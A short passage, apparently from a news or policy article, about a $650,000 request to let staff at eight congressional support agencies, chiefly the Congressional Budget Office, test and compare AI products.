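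Her smaller request is closer to what lawmakers need. It would give $650,000 to eight agencies that support Congress, so that their nontechnical staff could each compare at least two AI products. The largest share, $250,000, would go to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost. Its analysts might learn from their own tests how much work an AI agent saves, and could use what they find in estimates that every senator reads. Neither request would create a training office for the Senate.
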